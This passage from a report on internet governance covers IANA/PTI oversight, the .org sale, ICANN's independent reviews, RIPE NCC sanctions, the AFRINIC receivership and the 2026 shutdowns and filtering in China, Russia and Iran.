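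2. *Customer committee.* The committee sees from the monthly reports that PTI is missing its targets and asks for a plan to correct this. If the plan fails, the committee turns to the councils of ICANN's two domain policy bodies.

3. *Special review.* The councils can order a review without waiting for the five-year cycle, but each needs a supermajority. The review team looks for the cause of the delays. It can recommend changes to PTI's procedures or its contract, or it can recommend that ICANN consider separation.

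4. *Separation group.* If both councils agree, again by supermajority, and ICANN's board consents, a new working group considers what to do. It can propose a tender for a new operator, or that PTI become independent of ICANN.

5. *Decision.* The councils and the board vote on the proposal. If the board refuses, the Empowered Community can require it to reconsider. A board that still refused would risk arbitration and, in the end, removal.

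6. *Handover.* PTI must maintain a plan for transferring its work. ICANN signs a contract with the new operator, and Verisign begins to take root zone requests from it. The IETF and the regional registries can keep PTI or leave it, because they have their own agreements.

Under the old system, the Commerce Department could have chosen another contractor. The new procedure needs the consent of several groups with different interests, so no single government or company can take over the registry. But the groups might fail to agree when they should act. Nobody has yet tried to take the procedure beyond the complaint stage, and the slow pace of ordinary reviews gives some reason for doubt. The second review team first met in October 2023 and proposed minor, uncontested changes, but the board did not approve them until September 2025. A special review in a crisis would presumably move faster.

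### The opposition in Congress and in court

Many Republicans in Congress opposed the transition or wanted a veto over it. In 2015 the House passed the DOTCOM Act, which would have given Congress time to examine the plan before NTIA acted on it. Kehl opposed the bill in her testimony, arguing that NTIA could already reject a bad plan and that congressional interference would weaken the American position abroad.

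Senator Ted Cruz of Texas went further in June 2016 with the Protecting Internet Freedom Act, which would have barred NTIA from letting the contract lapse unless Congress passed a law to permit it. Cruz argued that without American supervision, Russia, China and Iran could gain influence over ICANN and use it to censor speech. NTIA replied that blocking the transition would make this more likely, because it would help governments that wanted the United Nations to take over. The Senate never voted on the bill.

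Two days before the contract expired, the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas asked a federal court in Texas to stop the transition. They argued that the root zone file was government property, which the administration could not give away without Congress's consent. The General Accounting Office had raised the question in 2000 without answering it. Its successor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded in September 2016 that the file was unlikely to be government property. Managing IP reported that the judge rejected the states' request on the afternoon of 30 September and that the contract expired at midnight.

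### The fears and the record since 2016

Cruz's prediction has not come true. Governments did not gain control of ICANN, and the bylaws limit their committee to giving advice and casting at most one vote in five. In 2022, ICANN declined Ukraine's request to act against Russia's domains. States that censor the internet still do so through their own providers, which the American contract had never prevented. NTIA's warning about the United Nations is harder to assess because nobody can know what would have happened if the contract had continued. Drazek and colleagues note that some governments would still prefer that a treaty organisation run the IANA functions.

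Supporters of the transition had worried more about a board that answered to nobody. Drazek and colleagues think the new checks have worked. By 2022 no group had asked the Empowered Community to overturn a board decision or remove a director, which they attribute to careful design and to the board avoiding decisions the groups might reverse. They cite the board's 2020 decision to block the sale of the .org domain to investors. But California's attorney general had also objected to that sale, so the case does not show how much the board feared the community. The community's powers may have gone unused because they deter the board, or because they are too cumbersome. Drazek and colleagues also have an interest in the system being judged a success, since all seven helped design it or worked for companies that depend on it. They acknowledge that parts of it were unfinished five years after the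 transition. In October 2021 ICANN still had no standing panel of arbitrators for independent reviews, although it had promised one before the transition.

The hardest technical task of these years was replacing the public key used to check the signatures on root zone data. Each resolver that checks those signatures stores its own copy of the key. ICANN planned to replace it for the first time on 11 October 2017, but measurements in the preceding months suggested that some resolvers might not be ready. A resolver with only the old key would have rejected every signed answer from the root, leaving its users unable to look up any name. ICANN postponed the change by a year, contacted the operators concerned and replaced the key successfully on 11 October 2018. This was two years after the American role had ended, so the new system of oversight deserves more of the credit than the old one.

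### How well the registry staff have performed

Two teams have reviewed PTI's work on names. The first finished in January 2021 and recommended amending the contract, according to ICANN's *First IANA Naming Function Review*. The second found no deficiencies in performance, according to a March 2025 version of ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Final Report*. No customer had taken a complaint as far as the ombudsman, and the Empowered Community had not intervened in PTI's affairs.

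The second review team made four recommendations. It asked ICANN to remove the technical details of root zone signing from the contract, because they become outdated, and to name the authority that sets them. It also asked ICANN to publish the contract with its amendments included and to leave more time between reviews. *IANA Naming Function Review 2* (Heineman and Koch, 2025), a presentation by the team's leaders, reported eight public comments and no disagreement with any recommendation. The board approved all four on 14 September 2025, and work on them has begun, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*.

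The team recommended publishing the contract because its own members had identified several problems in the text before discovering that ICANN had already corrected them in amendments that were hard to find. An outside customer would have had even more trouble working out what PTI had promised. The team did not compare PTI's results with those of the previous period, although the bylaws list this among its tasks. It reasoned that the first review's recommendations could not have affected the figures.

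A separate committee reviews PTI's work on IP addresses. PTI reports every month, the five regional registries combine the reports into an annual summary, and the committee invites comments before giving its opinion, according to the registries' joint body, the Number Resource Organization (2026). For 2025, the committee found that PTI met nearly all its targets for speed and accuracy. The exception was reverse DNS, the service that finds the name belonging to an IP address, which met its targets 80% of the time after delays in June. The committee published its findings on 30 March 2026. It had received no comments, according to CADE's *Review finds IANA numbering services met performance targets in 2025* (2026).

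IANA's customers have also answered surveys since 2013. In Echo Research's *IANA Global Customer Engagement Survey 2025-2026* (2026), 25 of 26 respondents (96%) were satisfied, and the other, a member of the customer committee, was neutral. All 26 called IANA effective in meeting their group's needs, and several praised its quick answers and helpful staff.

The sample was small and close to IANA. Echo Research invited 115 people in leadership or oversight roles, and 23% replied, down from 32% in the same groups a year earlier. Eight respondents were IETF leaders, but only one of the 21 invited members of the council for generic domains took part. Echo Research's *IANA Engagement Survey 2024* (2025) covered IANA's customers and outside stakeholders in a single study. In 2025 the firm surveyed the leadership groups separately from people who attend IANA's events, so the 96% applies only to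 the leadership groups.

Even a large survey of direct customers would measure little beyond the quality of routine service. In answering questions about its draft bylaws, ICANN (2016) defined the direct customers as the registries that run top-level domains, but conceded that every user of the domain name system could be called a consumer of IANA's services. Those users don't deal with IANA and have no opinion of its staff. Direct customers can judge whether PTI updates a record promptly, but prompt updates don't show whether ICANN makes fair rules about who gets a domain, or whether governments outside the process accept its authority. Good service in quiet years also doesn't show whether five groups could agree to replace a bad operator or a bad board.

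The surveys also cannot show that the transition improved the service, since largely the same staff did the work before and after it. Customers who are satisfied with the service can still worry about where it is based. When asked about the future, a member of the customer committee told Echo Research that IANA should consider how changing geopolitics affects trust in it, because it keeps the keys that protect the root zone only in the United States. Another respondent suggested adding sites in Singapore and Geneva.

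## 2016 to 2026: how the shared bodies fared under sanctions, lawsuits and war

The American contract had ended, but each shared body was still a private organisation under one country's law. ICANN is subject to California law. RIPE NCC, the regional registry for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, is an association in Amsterdam, and AFRINIC, the registry for Africa, is a company in Mauritius. Over the next ten years, governments, companies and courts made demands on all three.

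### European privacy law and the register of domain owners

ICANN's contracts used to require every company that sold names under .com, .org and the other generic domains to publish the buyer's name, postal address, email address and telephone number in a public directory called WHOIS. Police officers, trademark lawyers and security researchers used it to trace the owners of fraudulent sites, and spammers used it to collect addresses. European privacy officials had complained about it since 2003, with little effect.

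The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gave them a means of enforcement. From 25 May 2018, a company that published personal data without a legal basis risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Domain sellers with European customers would then have to break either the law or their contracts with ICANN. ICANN asked the privacy authorities to delay enforcement, without success. On 17 May its board adopted temporary rules, under which sellers would still collect the data but hide most of it from the public. Anyone with a good reason to see the hidden data would have to ask the seller.

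ICANN tried to at least keep the data being collected. EPAG, a domain name seller in Bonn, planned to stop recording separate technical and administrative contacts for each domain, and ICANN sued it on the day the law took effect. Within a week the regional court in Bonn rejected the application because ICANN had not shown why it needed more than the owner's details. An appeal in Cologne failed that August.

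The temporary rules lasted until August 2025, when a permanent policy replaced them. In 2023 ICANN opened a central form for requesting hidden data, but sellers do not have to use it. A 2022 EU directive on network security partly restored access by requiring registries and sellers to answer legitimate requests within 72 hours. It also requires them to verify ownership data.

The EU changed a worldwide register without needing any power over ICANN. Its law bound the domain sellers, and ICANN could not enforce contracts that its contractors could not lawfully carry out. Many sellers hid the details of all their customers, European or not, because one rule was easier to apply than two. Country-code domains largely avoided the dispute, since ICANN's contracts do not cover them and each already followed its own country's law.

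### The attempted sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, the non-profit that supports the IETF, announced that it would sell the Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org. Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, would pay $1.135 billion. More than ten million names ended in .org, and many belonged to charities. ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices that summer, and charities feared that a commercial owner would raise their fees or take down websites that annoyed companies and governments.

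The contract for .org required ICANN's consent to a change of control. Hundreds of organisations petitioned against the sale, but the Empowered Community had no vote on it because its powers do not cover ICANN's contracts with domain companies.

Xavier Becerra, California's attorney general, had authority over ICANN because he supervised the state's charitable corporations. In January 2020 he asked it for documents. On 15 April he urged it to reject the sale, complained that the buyer had disclosed too little about itself, and said his office would take whatever action it thought necessary. ICANN's board withheld its consent on 30 April, objecting to turning a non-profit into a company that answered to investors and carried $360 million of debt.

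The board might have refused anyway, since it had already postponed the decision several times under heavy criticism. But an official elected only by Californians helped decide who would run a domain that charities use worldwide. Most of those charities were probably grateful, though an attorney general with different views could use the same power in ways they would like less.

### Winning a review without winning the domain

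Namecheap, an American domain seller, challenged the removal of the .org price limit through the Independent Review Process (IRP), in which arbitrators decide whether ICANN has broken its own rules. They found that ICANN had not been open enough about its decision, but the contracts stayed the same. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Sophia Bekele cites this as one of several cases in which the winner gained little. Bekele has a stake in the argument because she founded DotConnectAfrica, which failed to get .africa.

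In 2012, DotConnectAfrica and a South African registry company both applied to run the .africa domain. The African Union backed the South African company. ICANN's board rejected DotConnectAfrica's application in 2013 on the advice of its governments' committee, but arbitrators ruled in July 2015 that the board had broken ICANN's bylaws. ICANN resumed examining the application, then rejected it because too few African governments supported it. DotConnectAfrica sued in California and lost because it had told the arbitrators that it could not sue ICANN. Its founder, Sophia Bekele, replies that this statement was true when the lawyers made it, and that her evidence of misconduct by ICANN's staff never reached a trial. The South African company has run .africa since 2017.

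Nu Dotco won ICANN's 2016 auction for .web with a $135 million bid funded by Verisign, which runs .com. Afilias, the runner-up, argued that this arrangement broke the auction's rules. In 2021 arbitrators found that ICANN had violated its bylaws by leaving the question undecided, but they sent it back to ICANN's board, which cleared Nu Dotco in 2023. The Afilias business, by then called Altanovo, began a second review and withdrew it in July 2026, according to Bekele's later article on CircleID.

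Dot Registry also won its review, and the arbitrators ordered ICANN to pay it $235,000, but Bekele notes that it never got .inc, .llc or .llp. Amazon fared better with .amazon, which Brazil and Peru opposed because it is the name of a region they share. The board refused the application in 2014 on the governments' advice. Arbitrators ruled for Amazon in 2017, and in 2019 the board let the application proceed although Brazil still objected. Bekele attributes that outcome to political intervention, but the board probably would not have reopened the matter if Amazon had lost its review.

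Bekele's complaint fairly describes most of these cases. The arbitrators' powers are limited for a reason. A rival also had a claim to .africa and to .web, so arbitrators who gave the name to the claimant would have decided against a company that was not a party to the case. But the limit also means that the dispute goes back to the board that broke the rules. Bekele puts the legal fees of a review in the millions of dollars, and few applicants can afford that for another hearing before the same directors.

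### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after the Russian invasion began, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation asked ICANN, on behalf of the people of Ukraine, for strict sanctions against Russia in the domain name system (Fedorov 2022). He asked ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф and the old Soviet domain .su, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*. He also asked it to have the certificates that let browsers connect securely to sites under those domains cancelled, and to shut down the root servers in Russia. RIPE NCC received a request to withdraw the address blocks of Russian networks, according to an email from the head of the North American registry (Curran 2022, *ICANN Response*).

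ICANN could have met part of Ukraine's 2022 request by having .ru, .рф and .su deleted from the root zone. Within about two days, as stored copies expired, most of the world would have lost access to every name under .ru, including the sites of Russians who opposed the war. Propaganda sites could have moved to another domain, and Russian providers might have switched to a national copy of the directory, which the government had been preparing since 2019. ICANN could not have revoked the domains' security certificates, which private companies issue, or shut down the root servers that other organisations operate.

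Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. "We have no sanction-levying authority," he wrote in a letter quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*. He added that ICANN acts to keep the internet's workings out of politics. The rules for country-code domains also included no procedure for removing one as a punishment.

Ukraine had no legal means of compelling ICANN. The United States did, but in April 2022 its Treasury Department, which administers American sanctions, issued a general licence for ordinary telecommunications and internet services involving Russia. The EU acted against Russian propaganda without touching the root zone. It banned the state outlets RT and Sputnik, and internet providers in its member states blocked their sites. So when ICANN refused Ukraine, the United States, which could have punished it, was content with the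 refusal.

### Sanctions on address holders

On the day of Ukraine's request, RIPE NCC's board resolved that war and political disputes should not affect the means of communication, and that the registry must remain neutral. The board promised to take "all lawful steps" to serve every member (RIPE NCC). On the registry's mailing list, Niels (2022) called its claim of neutrality underdeveloped (*RIPE NCC Executive Board Resolution on Provision of Critical Services*).

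The word "lawful" limited the promise, because RIPE NCC was already applying EU sanctions to some members. In late 2019 it had learned that two members in Iran and one in Syria might be on the EU's sanctions list. People and organisations on that list may not receive "economic resources" from anyone in the EU, and the authorities must freeze their assets. *How Sanctions Affect the RIPE NCC*, by the registry's chief legal officer, Fragkouli, explained that breaking these rules is a crime punishable by up to six years in prison.

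RIPE NCC asked the Dutch foreign ministry whether IP addresses counted as economic resources and, if so, whether it could get an exemption. The ministry answered in December 2020 that they did count, and that the regulation offered no legal basis for an exemption. But the ministry mainly wanted to stop listed organisations from getting more addresses or transferring those they had, and it accepted that RIPE NCC did not have to cancel the three members' registrations.

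This compromise works because RIPE NCC only keeps the record of who holds which addresses. Networks announce directly to one another which addresses they can deliver data to, without going through RIPE NCC. A sanctioned Iranian provider therefore stays online with the addresses it has, but cannot sell them or get more. If RIPE NCC had cancelled the registration, other networks might have stopped accepting the provider's announcements, because many check them against RIPE NCC's records.

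By July 2026 RIPE NCC had frozen the records of 25 holders and put 16 more on hold because they had not cooperated with its checks or could not produce the right documents (RIPE NCC (2026)). Together they had 4.83 million IPv4 addresses, about 90% of which belonged to two Iranian members on hold since August 2025. The screening also affected many holders who were not under sanctions. RIPE NCC had cleared 2,021 of the 2,172 alerts up to that date, but it treats every possible match as sanctioned until its staff have finished checking. Some members could not pay their fees. In 2021 RIPE NCC held back invoices to 75 members in Iran and Syria because its banks worried about American sanctions, which do not bind the registry itself.

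Russian networks have been treated more leniently. In 2022 the EU exempted resources "strictly necessary" to electronic communications from its sanctions on Russia, and the Dutch authorities confirmed in May 2023 that the exemption covered IP addresses (Fragkouli, 2023, *Dutch Authorities Confirm Internet Number Resources Fall Within Sanctions Exemption*). That presumably helps explain why only four of the 41 restricted holders in July 2026 were Russian, with 1,024 addresses in all, while 32 were Iranian. Most of the registry's community wants a general exemption, but only the EU can grant one, according to CENTR's *How to protect the neutrality of address stewards in Europe* (2021). European governments decide which members RIPE NCC may serve in full, even if it promises to treat them all alike.

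### AFRINIC: a dispute over six million addresses

AFRINIC's opponent was a private company, Cloud Innovation, which Lu Heng, a Chinese entrepreneur, had registered in the Seychelles. Between 2013 and 2016 AFRINIC issued it 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses. IPv4 is the older kind of address, and the registries have handed out nearly all of the roughly four billion that exist. Holders can lease or sell them, and in 2021 buyers paid $30 or more for each, so Cloud Innovation's addresses were worth about $200 million.

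The registry holds that addresses from Africa's share must serve networks in its region unless a policy allows otherwise. Cloud Innovation denies that its contract requires this, though nobody seriously doubts that its customers are mostly outside Africa. In November 2026, CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* linked the company to 81% of the registry's IPv4 addresses found in use outside Africa.

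AFRINIC's chronology of the lawsuits is the most detailed, though the registry was a party to them. In June 2020 AFRINIC told Cloud Innovation that the company was in breach of contract, and in March 2021 it gave the company 30 days to correct this. Cloud Innovation applied to the Supreme Court of Mauritius and obtained an interim order the next day. The court set the order aside on 7 July, and AFRINIC's board ended the contract on 8 July. A week later, with an appeal pending, the registry had to take the company back. On 23 July Cloud Innovation obtained another order, which froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts until October. The company lost its appeal in February 2022, but by then it had a further order that stopped AFRINIC from ending its membership.

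AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 59 cases up to October 2023, more than half of them brought by Cloud Innovation. The court turned down many of the company's applications, including one to seize the registry's entire stock of unused addresses. But a judge could grant an interim order within a day, sometimes after hearing only one side, while the company's $1.8 billion claim, filed in May 2021, still had no hearing date in 2023. Lu, however, wrote in Cloud Innovation's *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius* (2022) that a judge had rejected the accusation that the company was suing merely to harass, and had let its case go to trial.

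In mid-2022, companies linked to Cloud Innovation obtained court orders that, in AFRINIC's words, "effectively impeded" its board. One order barred the chief executive, Eddy Kayihura, from acting as a director until members had elected a new board. Directors' terms were running out and no election replaced them, so the board could no longer make valid decisions. The chief executive's post became vacant that November (AFRINIC).

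### A receiver and two elections

Cloud Innovation then asked the court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who runs a company in place of its directors. On 12 September 2023 the court appointed Vasoodayven Virasami, an official of the Mauritian insolvency service. He was to preserve the business and organise the election of a new board, according to Techweez's *Afrinet Internet Registry Placed Under Receivership* (2023). When opponents applied to remove the receiver, Cloud Innovation argued successfully that AFRINIC had no lawful directors who could take over, according to a case note by Wilberforce Chambers, a set of London barristers.

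No election took place for almost two years. In February 2025 Gowtamsingh Dabee replaced Virasami, with instructions to hold one by 25 April, according to *AFRINIC Recent developments impacts and risks* (2025), a briefing by ISPA, South Africa's association of internet providers. Before the vote, which eventually took place in June, the Mauritian companies registrar entered Cloud Innovation as a member of AFRINIC itself, a much stronger position than that of an ordinary address holder. The entry in effect gave the company a place in AFRINIC's governing body, according to *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) by the Internet Governance Project, a research group that Milton Mueller helped to found. ICANN and Tanzania's association of internet providers challenged the preparations for the election in court. The court dismissed both challenges on 19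 June, and the Internet Governance Project thought ICANN had overreached.

Voting ended on 23 June amid fraud complaints to the police. Two days later Dabee annulled the election after objections from ICANN, the Mauritian government and others. ISPA, one of the objectors, gives this account in its *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025). The court extended the deadline to 30 September. In July Cloud Innovation petitioned to have AFRINIC wound up, arguing that liquidation was the only way to protect the networks it served.

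The petition led the Mauritian government to make AFRINIC a "declared company" on 18 July, a status that allows official investigation. In its notice, reproduced in a mailing-list message titled *AfriNIC news*, the government called the receivership legally questionable and complained that two receivers had failed to hold an election in time. It also put the start of the receivership "in or about 2024", a year too late.

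In September 2025 AFRINIC's members elected eight directors (AFRINIC 2025). The other registries' joint body, NRO (2025), welcomed the result and thanked the staff for keeping operations running for three years. But the new board did not get full control. In October it joined the receiver in asking the court to end the receivership (AFRINIC). According to the board's March 2026 update to members (AFRINIC), Cloud Innovation objected and asked the court to annul the directors' appointment. The company also opposed any change to the bylaws and tried to stop the registry from issuing addresses.

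ICANN became a party to the winding-up case on 14 May 2026. On the same day the court issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation because its affiliate Larus had wrongly suggested in a publication that judges had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses (AFRINIC (2026)). ICANN also faced suspicions about its own conduct, and its chief executive, Lindqvist (2026), denied that money given to Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, had paid for any work on AFRINIC's elections.

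On 24 August 2026 AFRINIC's board named Mike Silber as chief executive, with the receiver's consent (AFRINIC (2026)). Silber, a South African lawyer and former ICANN director, takes office on 1 January 2027, filling a post that has been vacant for more than four years. The lawsuits remain unresolved. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi (2026)) reported that in November the receiver was trying to have Cloud Innovation's name removed from the company register, while the company cited a June 2025 court order that it said entitled it to be there. The winding-up petition should return to court in February 2027, according to unnamed sources in CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*.

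DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) presents Silber's appointment as proof that the internet's community can manage a crisis "without external interference". The article, on the blog of Germany's domain registry, dates the loss of AFRINIC's board to 2024 and the new election to 2026, but AFRINIC's documents give 2022 and 2025. Its conclusion is also hard to accept, because a Mauritian court set the election date, the court's receiver ran the election, and the board still needed the receiver's agreement to hire a chief executive.

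The crisis harmed the registry more than the network. African providers stayed online because the addresses they already had kept working, and AFRINIC also issued new ones under the receiver. But it lost the ability to enforce its own rules. More than six years after AFRINIC first wrote to Cloud Innovation, the company still holds the disputed addresses.

### Who could give a binding order

Governments that could not punish anyone at a shared body, or the companies it relied on, failed to change its decisions. Ukraine could not get .ru deleted, and Brazil could not stop .amazon. The Dutch state, however, could prosecute RIPE NCC, and a Mauritian judge could freeze AFRINIC's money. The EU changed ICANN's rules from abroad because it could fine the companies ICANN relied on.

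A home state's wishes mattered less than what its law allowed other people to do. Cloud Innovation paralysed AFRINIC, the African address registry based in Mauritius, with company law and injunctions, which are open to anyone with a contract and enough money for lawyers. Mauritius had not set out to control Africa's addresses, and its government sided with AFRINIC against the winding-up petition.

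ICANN has fared better in its home courts. Americans who had won damages from Iran, Syria and North Korea over terrorist attacks asked US courts to make ICANN hand over those countries' domains. The US government supported ICANN, and in August 2016 a federal appeals court refused the request because a transfer would have harmed the many other people who depend on the domains. American sanctions still require ICANN to seek licences for some of its dealings, and in 2018 an ICANN working group recommended that it ask the Treasury for a general licence. Later judges and officials may not show the same restraint.

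A treaty organisation would be better protected. The International Telecommunication Union has immunity from the Swiss courts, so no company could freeze its accounts in Geneva as Cloud Innovation froze AFRINIC's. But immunity also stops people with good claims from suing. If ICANN had been immune, it would have had no reason to fear California's attorney general over .org, and DotConnectAfrica could not have brought the lawsuit it lost against ICANN.

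The registries have looked for a remedy that does not require a treaty. A 2001 policy sets the conditions for ICANN to recognise a new regional registry, but it contains no procedure for replacing one that has failed. In 2025 the registries published draft rules that would allow ICANN to withdraw recognition and would require each registry to prepare for a handover. With such rules, ICANN could have done more in 2022 than write letters. But the rules would not bind courts, so a court in the failing registry's country could still order it to keep its database where it was.

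## 2010 to 2026: national controls and how far the internet has fragmented

Most governments that want to control the internet can do so by acting on the networks, companies and users in their own territory, without putting pressure on the shared bodies. Since about 2010 several have done this on a scale that led journalists to write of a "splinternet". Whether the internet has fragmented depends partly on what counts as fragmentation.

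### Two views of fragmentation

*Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016), a paper for the World Economic Forum, divides fragmentation into three kinds. Technical fragmentation means conditions in the infrastructure that stop systems from exchanging data fully or from working the same way everywhere. Governmental fragmentation means state policies that prevent people from using the internet to create, share or reach information. Commercial fragmentation means business practices with the same effect.

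They listed 28 examples, many of them minor. One technical example is the split between IPv4 and its successor, IPv6, which cannot exchange data directly, so networks have to run both during a very long changeover. They listed a rival DNS root with powerful backers only as a possibility. They also noted that some fragmentation is useful, such as when a company uses a firewall to separate its own computers from the open internet.

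Milton Mueller thinks the word "fragmentation" is misleading. In his 2017 book *Will the Internet Fragment?* he argued that the internet has always consisted of self-governing networks that choose what traffic to accept but all use the same protocols. Network effects hold them together, because a network becomes more useful as more people join it, and a part that breaks away loses most of that value. In *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, his summary of the book, he calls most of what governments do "alignment", an attempt to make a global network fit territorial borders. He does not think alignment is harmless, and he lists Brazil, Germany and the United States among the governments that want it.

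This disagreement is partly about vocabulary and partly about facts that can be checked. If states are only fitting the network to their borders, the common names, numbers and protocols should survive even where control is tightest, and a blocked connection should work again once the government lifts the block.

### Control without leaving the shared root

Filtering interferes with one of the steps a browser takes to reach a site. Internet providers can block DNS lookups for the site on a government's order. Equipment on the line can also look for the site's name, which browsers usually send unencrypted at the start of a secure connection, and then break the connection. Filtering is easier if the state licenses only a few companies to run international links, because the equipment can then go in a few places.

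Data-location rules, app bans and shutdowns all leave the root zone unchanged. Data-location rules require companies to store citizens' data on servers inside the country, where the police and courts can reach it. App bans work through the companies that distribute the apps. When India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, after a deadly border clash, Apple and Google removed them from their Indian stores. In a shutdown, the state orders operators to stop carrying traffic altogether.

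### China: filters at the border

Chinese rules from 1996 require international traffic to pass through government-approved gateways. Filters at these gateways, known abroad as the Great Firewall, inspect DNS queries that cross the border. When a query names a banned site, the filters send a false answer that arrives before the real one.

In March 2010 the system briefly affected people outside China. An engineer at Chile's domain registry noticed that queries to a root server were returning false addresses for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The queries had travelled to a copy of the server in Beijing, and filters had tampered with the traffic on the way. Netnod, the Swedish operator of that root server, stopped offering the Beijing copy to networks abroad.

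Since 2017, a Chinese cybersecurity law has required operators of critical systems to keep personal data in China. That year, Apple removed VPN (virtual private network) apps from its Chinese store. These apps send a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, which hides the traffic's destination from local filters. In 2018, Apple moved its mainland customers' iCloud data to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government.

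China still uses the same shared registries as other countries. The root zone lists .cn, and China's national registry gets its IP addresses from the regional registry for Asia and the Pacific. Foreign researchers who tried to put sensors on Chinese cloud services met commercial and legal obstacles, not incompatible technology. *Split Skies* (2026) describes their network telescope, a set of addresses that records unsolicited traffic such as attackers' scans. Because of local providers' business practices and strict sign-up rules, the researchers turned to the cloud company Tencent, but its management tools were unreliable inside China. Once the sensors in the region were running, they recorded heavy scanning that the Western ones did not.

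### Russia: filters inside every provider

Russia had many internet providers with their own foreign links, so it could not filter traffic at a few gateways. Until 2019 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, kept a list of banned sites, and each provider blocked them in its own way. In April 2018 Roskomnadzor tried to stop the messaging service Telegram by having providers block millions of IP addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, whose cloud services Telegram was using. Many unrelated services failed, but Telegram mostly kept working.

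Russia's "sovereign internet" law of 2019 made providers install filtering equipment that the regulator Roskomnadzor controls centrally. The computer scientist Roya Ensafi said the boxes cost a few thousand dollars each and other countries could easily copy the system (University of Michigan, *How Russia's online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide*, 2019). In *TSPU*, the Russian abbreviation for the equipment, Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022) found that 70% of the devices were at most two network steps from the user. Filters that close to users can also act on domestic traffic. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the authorities can use the equipment to shut down the internet during protests or Ukrainian drone attacks.

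The law also set up a national domain name system parallel to the shared one. Officials presented it as insurance against a foreign cut-off, which Ukraine asked ICANN to impose in 2022. In February 2026 at least 13 sites disappeared from the national system, including YouTube, WhatsApp, Facebook and *The Moscow Times*. Browsers that relied on it showed an error that the names did not exist, according to Asia-Plus' *Russia removes WhatsApp, Facebook, YouTube, and major news sites from national DNS* (2026).

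This comes closest to a split in the naming system, since whether a name exists now depends on which directory the user's resolver consults. But the deletion was neither necessary nor sufficient for blocking. Roskomnadzor had already limited WhatsApp calls in August 2025 and stopped new registrations in October, and by the end of the year more than 90% of connection attempts failed, according to *Russia's WhatsApp Ban* (2026) by BISI, a British research institute. BISI describes YouTube as completely blocked from 11 February, but Meduza's *This was Russia today* (2026) found the reality "far messier" and judged that the "kill switch" was not working. Several people told The Moscow Times (2026) that they could still open WhatsApp through a VPN. Roskomnadzor confirmed that month that it had also blocked 469 VPN services.

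### Iran: two shutdowns in 2026

Almost all of Iran's international traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). The government has also built a domestic network intended to keep banks, government offices and approved services running when the foreign links are closed. Madory, an analyst at the network monitoring company Kentik, helped to map this network from inside in 2012 (Madory 2026, *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*). It used addresses beginning with 10, which internet standards reserve for private networks and which nobody can reach from outside, so even a network built for isolation followed the shared numbering rules.

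On 8 January 2026, during protests over the cost of living, TIC withdrew nearly all of Iran's IPv6 routes, the announcements that tell other networks where to send data. IPv6 carried less than 1% of the country's incoming traffic, so few people would have noticed. The remaining traffic began to collapse at 8 p.m. local time and had almost stopped by 10.15 p.m. The domestic network and the special SIM cards of privileged users also stopped working, although both had survived a shutdown in June 2025. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, cites another group's view that the authorities had acted in a rush.

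Access began to return on 18 January, but only to approved services. These included Google, GitHub and the chatbot ChatGPT, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X still required tools to evade the filters, and WhatsApp, which had generally worked before January, was blocked. Traffic remained at about a quarter of its earlier level.

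The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted until 26 May. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026), written after 48 days, already ranked it as the longest national shutdown since Libya's in 2011. This time the system of exceptions was ready. Officials and the government's allies used unfiltered "white SIM cards", and state-backed mobile operators sold "Pro Internet" cards to a limited group of customers. A government spokesperson said that access was going to those who could "carry the voice of the government further". Madory explains that Iran kept its IPv4 routes in place to allow these exceptions, because if TIC had withdrawn them, nobody in Iran could have received foreign traffic.

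A month after the shutdown ended, users in Iran said their connections had become slower still and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN (Habibinia, 2026, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*).

Satellite links offered a way around TIC. Activists smuggled in terminals for Starlink, an American satellite service that has no Iranian licence. Iran complained to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU's Radio Regulations Board "strongly" urged Norway, which shares responsibility for registering Starlink's satellites with the ITU, to have the service disabled in Iran. The board cannot enforce its decisions, and Starlink kept operating, although Iran jammed it in some cities.

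### What measurements from outside can detect

In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) compared three ways of observing the two shutdowns. They examined public records of routes, which show whether networks still announce their addresses. They took daily figures from Censys, a company that scans the whole internet and counts the addresses that reply. They also sent test messages to 4,417 Iranian addresses, one in each announced block, from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York.

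Routing data showed almost no sign of Iran's 2026 shutdown. The share of the country's IPv4 address blocks with a visible route stayed between 80% and 88% throughout, because TIC kept announcing the addresses while discarding the data sent to them. In the 2019 shutdown, that share had fallen from 85% to 55%. Test messages did reveal the 2026 shutdown. In April, about 97% of the addresses did not reply, and the results were nearly the same from all five cities. On 26 May, the share that could be reached rose from about 2% to 10.5% within some 18 hours, and the same blocks changed in tests from every city. The two researchers conclude that one central authority had switched the connection back on.

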